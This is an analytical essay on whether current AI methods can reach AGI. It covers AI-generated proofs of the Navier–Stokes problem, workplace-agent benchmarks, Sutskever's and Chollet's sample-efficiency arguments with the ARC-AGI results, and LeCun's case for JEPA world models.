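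The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They built blow-ups out of an infinite series of layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. The AI-generated proof seems to have overcome that last obstacle.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the process but not the model's training. OpenAI ran many copies of an unreleased model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with other agents in their group. It gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. It also tried other famous problems and some easier ones.

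About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in roughly 50 hours by finding a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to combine the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

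The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, or around 13 million tokens per agent if the 10,000 agents wrote nearly all of them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computation cost several million dollars. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work that he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.

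People chose the problems, moved the agents around and decided when to share results between groups, but OpenAI doesn't describe these people as contributing any of the mathematics. The agents finished a programme that other people had started, but so do most human mathematicians who solve a famous problem. The proof therefore shows that a language model can supply a missing idea, but it is much weaker evidence that one could have started the programme.

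It also leaves some doubt about which ingredients were responsible. OpenAI saw a "step change" in the model's performance and has not explained it, so the training could include a new basic idea. But Anthropic's models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis less than three months later. Both companies may have found something new, but it seems more likely that the known methods were enough, especially since public models were already solving smaller open problems over the summer.

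### From one proof to hundreds

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. It puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, whereas the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 problems, or 34%. OpenAI did not say which of the other 3,600 or so problems its agents had failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of problems are hard for them.

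On average, these results each took about three hours of computing at the level of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, without a swarm of agents. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into 1 to 20 million tokens, about as many as a single agent used in the Navier–Stokes effort. Ten results that OpenAI published in August had cost even less, around $2,000 of tokens in total at its listed prices, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

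Mathematicians found real ideas in the October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He recognised it in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. This illustrates why "recombination" is a weak objection, because the model reused a human technique in a way that Sauer had missed.

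A company that chooses which successes to publish can make its model look more capable than it is. Two other kinds of evidence partly avoid this problem. One is the test described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), in which mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research and referees marked the answers of several AI systems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that at least one of four systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. These results date from June, before the Navier–Stokes model existed.

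djbinder instead measured how many important problems had fallen. The method was to rank open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then check when each was resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Some of the 32 were the work of people with heavy AI assistance, so the count measures what mathematicians and AI achieved together.

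Frequent mention is a crude measure of importance, since it favours old problems with catchy names, but it doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of what to publish. Most of AI's results on the top 300 problems were not counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by searching through a huge number of cases. Among these problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in the October release.

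Some critics think the proofs are worth much less than they appear. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem only after they have read, criticised and absorbed its proof. Hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the attention this requires. They have a point about readability, since Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. But their argument is mainly about what mathematics gains from such proofs, and doesn't show that the models can't find them. The quick reuse of the unit distance technique also suggests that people can learn from some of them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results but expects that their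 clever new ideas would lead to some once people understood them.

A better reason to doubt that the models are complete mathematicians is that people posed nearly all of these problems. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, which made MRI scans much faster by reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors first had to suspect that this was possible, and the mathematician doubts that current models would have asked the right questions. Nobody has tested this claim. A fair test might be to have models propose research directions and see which ones other people took up, but that would take a few years.

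### Do proof checkers vindicate Marcus?

Marcus proposes that the missing ingredient is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies exact rules to symbols, as a calculator does. The rules of long multiplication work as well on thirty digits as on three, but a network that has only learned from examples isn't guaranteed to generalize this way. Marcus has argued since 1998 that networks often go wrong when a problem is unlike their training data. He also says that the mind has many parts and does more than predict sequences. He therefore prefers modular systems, and his favourite is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules.

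Marcus's *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* treats disappointing results at Meta and xAI as two hugely expensive failed experiments. In 2020, he had urged the field to work on neurosymbolic AI and world models instead of scaling. But OpenAI and Anthropic were scaling up similar methods at the same time as Meta and xAI, and did much better. The failures could be due to poor execution at two companies, and they are weak evidence about whether the methods have a limit.

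The mathematics of 2026 is more favourable to Marcus's view, because it involved a lot of symbolic software. In April, a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved a problem in Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. The team combined code written by language models with formal proof checking and SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI have wanted combinations like this for years.

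None of this required a new kind of network, though. When a language model uses a SAT solver or a proof checker, it writes the code as ordinary tokens, another program runs it, and the model reads the output as more tokens. Symbolic programs can also supply the rewards in training, as they did for R1-Zero. The transformer, pre-training and reinforcement learning are unchanged, so using such tools is a refinement.

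The tools also seem to have done less of the reasoning than one might expect. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents had their solution before GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours on the Lean version. The agents could run code while working, and OpenAI hasn't said how much they relied on it. More than half of the problems in the October release came without a complete Lean proof, yet by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs and repaired 14 others. Four days is too short to check 722 manuscripts, so more errors have probably come to light since. But a model that couldn't reason reliably in ordinary mathematical prose would have produced far more obvious failures.

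Marcus could fairly reply that a language model connected to a proof checker is a neurosymbolic system, whatever its developers call it. If he is claiming only that networks do exact work better with symbolic tools, the results from 2026 support him. The evidence so far is against the stronger claim that AGI needs symbolic reasoning built into its architecture. To revive that claim, someone would have to build such a system and show that it beats an equally expensive language model with the same tools.

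### Paid work

Most paid work has no proof checker. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

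Those numbers show no obvious limit on progress. But a freelancer who failed three projects in five would soon run out of clients, and one might have expected a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis to do better. AGI would have to complete ordinary projects as well as help with advanced mathematics.

METR's time horizons show the same contrast between checkable and less checkable work. METR measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

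The models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring, a skill close to the one in the compressed sensing example. However, METR found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

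OpenAI's figures for its own research come from tasks that people wanted done. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Results also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

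In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses this data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A constant gap would matter little, since with task length doubling every 3.6 months, real work would catch up with today's benchmarks in about a year and a half.

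The choice of 80% strongly affects this argument. A common way to model such data is to assume that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Under that assumption, a line through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives the following rough estimates.

| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
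| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is less certain because it extends the line well below two hours, though it happens to agree with Naam's figure for October. At 50%, progress on real work was only somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the October figure, and much of that difference may come from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast.

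Naam is therefore right about reliability, but the data don't support the broader idea that progress in real work has been slow. Agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a surprising number of short ones. Part of this could be a selection effect, since researchers may hand over trickier tasks of the same length as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Ambiguous requests and faulty tools are less likely explanations, because Naam has already adjusted the 16-minute figure for them.

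A task that takes an expert 15 minutes can't involve much difficult reasoning compared with Navier–Stokes. Many of the failures may instead come from missing context, such as what a colleague meant or what the team tried last month. An employee picks up this context over the first few weeks of a job. A mathematical problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, and the relevant literature is mostly public.

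Better notes and reinforcement learning on messier tasks might give agents that context too. If they don't, agents will probably need continual learning, and possibly a new concept, to do paid work. Companies could test this by comparing how often an agent succeeds at short tasks in its first and tenth weeks on a project.

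## Learning from few examples: Sutskever's objection and the ARC-AGI tests

A new employee can learn an unfamiliar job in a few months, with far less practice than a language model would need. Ilya Sutskever thinks this difference points to a missing idea. He helped create AlexNet, was OpenAI's chief scientist and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Part of the problem is sample efficiency, or how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. Models also often fail to carry a skill over to a slightly different setting.

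In one of Sutskever's examples, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first. Yet the same model may do extremely well in programming contests. To explain this, he describes two students. One practises contest programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

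### Back to research?

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when pre-training gave companies a low-risk way to turn money into better models. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, so he thinks the field has returned to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Steadily rising test scores are therefore consistent with his view.

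The division into ages is too simple. OpenAI developed reasoning models in the middle of the age of scaling, and better methods cut the cost of pre-training throughout it. Scale also didn't account for all the progress in 2026, when Anthropic reached the frontier with fairly modest training runs. Sutskever could count that progress as research, but it doesn't show that the research produced a new basic idea.

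He did mention one improvement, a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from an attempt only after finishing it. With a value function, a model that gave up on an approach after a thousand steps could learn immediately that the approach was poor. But Sutskever said a model can do all the same things without a value function, only more slowly, which makes it a refinement.

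He believes that human learning depends on some deeper principle, and said he had opinions about it that he couldn't discuss freely. His company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. The company had raised $3 billion, and Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that what matters is how a company uses its computing power, and that larger companies have to divide theirs among many projects. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

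This is a fair point about finding an idea, but recognising its importance may take more compute. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with the size of the training run, so a small company could test an important new idea and see only a modest gain. Outsiders can't judge the principle Sutskever has in mind without knowing what it is, but they can check whether the gap it would explain is as large as he thinks.

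### How large is the gap?

Driving is a common example. A learner who practises for 50 hours at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 1,250 miles. Waymo's driverless system has driven more than 200 million miles, about 160,000 times as far. Sutskever, repeating a point by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, puts the learner's practice at 10 hours, which would make the ratio about 800,000.

These ratios compare different things. Waymo's cars were already driving without anyone at the wheel for most of those miles, so the system didn't need all of them to learn to drive. But it also practised a great deal in simulation. And a teenager with 50 hours of practice is a fairly dangerous driver.

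An obvious reply to Sutskever is that the teenager has already learned a lot. By 16, someone awake for 14 hours a day has had about 82,000 hours of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do.

| What counts as practice | Teenager | Waymo, at 25 miles per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 50 hours | 8 million hours | 160,000 |
| All waking life to age 16 | 82,000 hours | 8 million hours | about 100 |

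Counting the teenager's childhood as learning time removes most of the gap. The remaining gap is still large, especially since the teenager also learned to talk, read and cook in the same 82,000 hours.

Evolution could account for some of the rest. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved specific instincts for them. People still learn both well, so he concludes that they have a better general method of learning.

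The size of the human genome supports him on this. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding up to 2 bits, so it can store at most about 750 megabytes. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, roughly a thousand times as much. Evolution can't have given people nearly as much detailed knowledge as a large model has, but it could have given them some useful instincts and a very good way of learning. That would explain where the human advantage came from, but it wouldn't show that models have it too. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case a better learning method might not be enough.

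A fairer comparison would let both the human and the model use their prior knowledge, with pre-training as the model's substitute for evolution and childhood, and measure how quickly each learns something new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed something similar in 2019.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knows and how much practice it gets. A program that has played millions of games of Go may be very skilled without being intelligent in this sense. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a stricter standard than doing almost any intellectual task as well as a capable person, because it excludes a system that needs far more practice than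 a person to reach that level.

To measure this, Chollet made ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles that Pathway later used to test BDH-CQ. The solver usually sees about three pairs of grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that the black squares enclosed by green have turned yellow. Loops with a gap stay black inside, but green squares that touch only at their corners still count as connected. Most people see the rule within seconds. It requires only ideas such as "inside" and "outside", which children usually have by the age of four.

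### The first two versions

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to resist memorisation. Every puzzle has its own rule, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger pre-training runs helped little, and base models still did poorly in March 2026.

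Two methods raised the scores in 2024. The first, test-time training, briefly trains a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before the network answers, and it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. The second was reasoning, which began with o1 and o3. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% at $2.33 per puzzle, or 88% at $0.67 with less reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

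ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. A solver might have to apply several rules in order or work out what a symbol stands for, which makes blind search and shallow reasoning less useful. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, but at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle. Reasoning models at first scored in the low single digits.

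| System | Period | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner (NVARC) | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with extra software that checks and revises answers | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high setting | Mid-2026 | 72% | $2.74 |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored more than 90% on both versions at very little cost. Open systems reached a similar level in the 2026 contest. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the best, Fields Model, scored 91.25%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

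Some of these gains probably came from practice. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, it sent the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning used the correct colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that its training data included a lot of ARC material, by accident or on purpose. A company could also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few rules in the test would be new to the model. It would then be like the student with 10,000 hours of practice, although nobody knows how much of the score such practice explains.

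### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has at most seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. To try to keep the games varied, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

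The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model earns (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games and that every frontier model scored below 1%. The foundation planned to stop a model at five times the human count, and under that limit any finished level would earn at least 4%. The scores below 1% therefore suggest that the early models failed to finish most levels, not just that they were slow.

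The scores then rose quickly. The official setup keeps only the notes a model chooses to write between moves. The other column shows results when the software also kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised it once it got too long.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Official setup | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 1.5% | |
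| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a threefold gain, but going from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so those two scores may come from different sets of games. Either way, much of the early failure came from making the model restart its reasoning after every move. A person playing the game keeps their memory, so the results with retained reasoning seem the fairer comparison. The models also improved, since scores in the official setup rose from below 1% to 81.2%.

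In an early test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using software built specially for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game using the same software. The settings that helped GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, were general and available to any customer.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the model with about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning retained, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten first-time players, which The Decoder described as the standard at the launch. Still, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency, and they lost it within six months.

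Astra needed less experience than a typical person but still cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $139 per game, since there are only 135 games in total. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it.

### Known ingredients, or something new?

Chollet and colleagues consider long chains of thought an advance comparable to the transformer. On that view, the big jump on ARC-AGI-1 needed a new basic idea, which arrived in 2024. It is harder to say whether the gains since then needed another.

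In January 2026, the same report predicted that engineering could close the accuracy gap on the first two versions, but that closing the efficiency gap would take fundamental science and new ideas. The contest entries are the best evidence on this, because their methods are public. The winning methods in 2025 were test-time training and computer-generated practice puzzles. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs, for a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. That round ended on 30 June, and Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56%. All of these methods are refinements of existing ones. Test-time training does change a model's weights after release, but only by ordinary gradient descent, and usually only for the puzzle at hand.

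It seems unlikely that high scores on ARC-AGI-3 required a secret idea. Three companies made large gains within a few months, and a small open model achieved most of that improvement with known methods. A new idea could still explain the closed models' scores, and ARC Prize itself calls Astra a step change.

Some very small networks got surprisingly far without pre-training on text or writing a chain of thought. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters, about 230,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The network f takes the puzzle x, a draft answer y and a set of working numbers z. It repeats the first of these updates several times, then does the second:

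z ← f(x, y, z)

y ← f(y, z)

The model goes through this whole cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct a bad first answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that one trained version had reached at least 94% of its final accuracy after the first cycle, which weakens the case that the repetition is a new way to reason. Repetition may matter more in training, where the network learns to improve answers of varying quality, than when it solves a puzzle.

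CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts with random weights for each puzzle and spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description that fits the examples. A short description is more likely to capture the real rule than a list of coloured squares is. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, learning each one from that puzzle alone, which is about as sample-efficient as a program can be. By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

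These results show that a learner can find a rule from three examples without first training on the whole web. But designers can build much of the relevant knowledge into such systems, such as the fact that a rule usually still works on a rotated grid. A program with no neural network can do something similar. In Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a purely symbolic system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. None of these systems can hold a conversation or write a business plan. Small recursive networks will remain specialized, and won't rival pre-training, until somebody gets one to learn efficiently across many subjects.

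### Does AGI need to learn as efficiently as people?

Abundant data can make up for poor sample efficiency in some jobs. Waymo's system learned to drive from far more practice than any person gets, but that makes no difference to its passengers. Needing more practice also matters less when many copies of a system can share what they learn. Suppose a person takes six months to learn a job and a model needs a thousand times as much practice, or 500 years. If 10,000 copies practised at once and pooled what they learned, they would finish in about 18 days.

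Pooling experience across copies of a model doesn't help when the experience exists in only one place. A company has one history and one set of clients, so running more copies can't provide more experience of its last merger. A scientist with a new instrument may have only a few measurements. Chollet's foundation argues that reasoning models do well only where their training covered the subject and a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 fit this claim, and so do many of the failures in paid work.

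For such cases, a model could learn from what is in its context, as Astra did in the games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, who wrote the best paper in the 2026 contest, gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. The same approach could work in an office. If an employee reads and hears 30,000 words a day, a million-token context would hold only about five working weeks of them, so the model would need summaries or a searchable record for anything older.

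ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that this kind of learning can match people over short periods. Most of the games take a person a few minutes, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win. By contrast, an employee may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was right, and by then the circumstances may have changed. The games also test whether a player can find a rule that somebody else invented. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will instead test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

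So AGI probably needs human sample efficiency, or a substitute for it, only where experience is scarce. Learning in context is already a good substitute when the task is short. Sutskever's objection is strongest for skills that take a person months to acquire and that nobody has written down. If summaries and searchable records turn out to be enough for those skills too, the principle he thinks is missing might make AGI cheaper without being necessary for it.

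## World models: LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens

Unlike Sutskever, Yann LeCun has published his idea of what is missing. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spent about 12 years at Meta and became its chief AI scientist. He left in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He believes human-level AI needs a world model, which he defines as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He wants to train it mainly on video and other sensory data. In September 2026, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, he was still telling audiences that language models are not a viable path to human-like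 intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

### The case against language models

One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data a language model and a child receive. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he put a large model's training text at about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through vision alone, 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting. Much of this knowledge never appears in text because people already share it and don't need to write it down.

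But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier, whereas people tend to write about things worth mentioning. LeCun agrees that language is more compressed, but replies that repetition helps a network that learns by predicting missing parts of its data. Children who are blind from birth are a bigger problem for the comparison, because they get none of the visual data and still grow up with normal intelligence. They do have touch, which LeCun thinks carries a similar amount of data. Many language models now learn from images too, so the dispute is increasingly about how best to learn from sensory data.

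Another argument concerns errors, which can build up because a language model continues from the tokens it has already written. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, independently of the others, and that nothing can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Halving e only doubles the answer length at which the model achieves a given accuracy. LeCun called such models "doomed" in his slides for a seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

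The algebra is correct, but today's models don't behave this way. Each agent in the Navier–Stokes effort may have written around 13 million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, an agent would need an error rate of about one in 19 million to have an even chance of writing that many without a fatal mistake.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and errors are permanent. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Permanence is the least realistic assumption for reasoning models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, find the mistake and correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets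 longer. R1-Zero learned to correct its mistakes this way without being shown how.

Miranda suggests treating a language model as either on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each token and gets back on with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table uses e = 0.001 and an invented recovery rate of r = 0.01.

| Length in tokens | On track at the end, if errors are permanent | On track at the end, if the model can recover |
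|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.9% |

The argument still has some force where nothing reveals a mistake. A model can go back when a program crashes or a proof fails to check, but a wrong assumption about what a client wants can spoil everything that follows. OpenAI's research agents did fail more often on longer tasks, but their success rate declined much more slowly than the formula implies. If they had made fatal errors at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would have squared their success rate, taking it from 46% to 21%. In October it fell only to 35%. The difference might come from the agents recovering from mistakes or from some tasks being easier than others.

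LeCun also argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, because they spend the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. He expected systems that could plan to have a very different design. Six months later, o1 kept the old design but spent more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens. In May 2026, LeCun still said that language models can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with agents that can finish more than a day's programming work.

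LeCun's argument is more convincing for physical movement. A language model can break a trip from New York to Paris into getting to the airport and catching a plane, and can break getting to the airport into smaller steps, such as finding a taxi. But words can't specify the muscle movements needed to get up from a chair. He thinks an intelligent system must plan at all these levels, and said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train one to do so.

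### How a JEPA learns

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried for about ten years, without much success, to get networks to learn from video by predicting the next frame, much as a language model predicts the next token. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are far too many possible frames to list. When a camera pans across a room, a network may be able to predict that a wall will appear, but not the texture of the carpet. If the training error depends on every pixel, the network wastes much of its capacity trying to predict such details.

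LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). JEPA predicts a representation (a list of numbers that acts as a summary) of the missing part of its input, rather than the pixels themselves.

Training starts with a video clip y and a copy x with some regions hidden. A network called the encoder, E, turns the visible parts into a representation. A second network, the predictor P, takes that representation and the positions of the hidden regions, and predicts the representation that the encoder would give those regions if it could see them. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual representations. In Assran, Bardes and colleagues' *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the best-known JEPA for video, it is

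‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Δ marks the hidden positions, ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, and Ē is a slightly different copy of the encoder. Gradient descent adjusts both E and P to reduce the error. Since the predictor has to match the encoder's output, the encoder does best by keeping predictable information and dropping the rest. On a windy street, it can record that the leaves are moving without recording where each leaf is.

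If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every clip, the predictor can do the same, so the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Older methods prevent it by also showing the network unrelated images and pushing their representations apart. V-JEPA 2 instead uses the copy Ē, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights. Gradient descent never adjusts Ē directly, so it can't pull the target towards the prediction, and in practice this is enough to avoid collapse.

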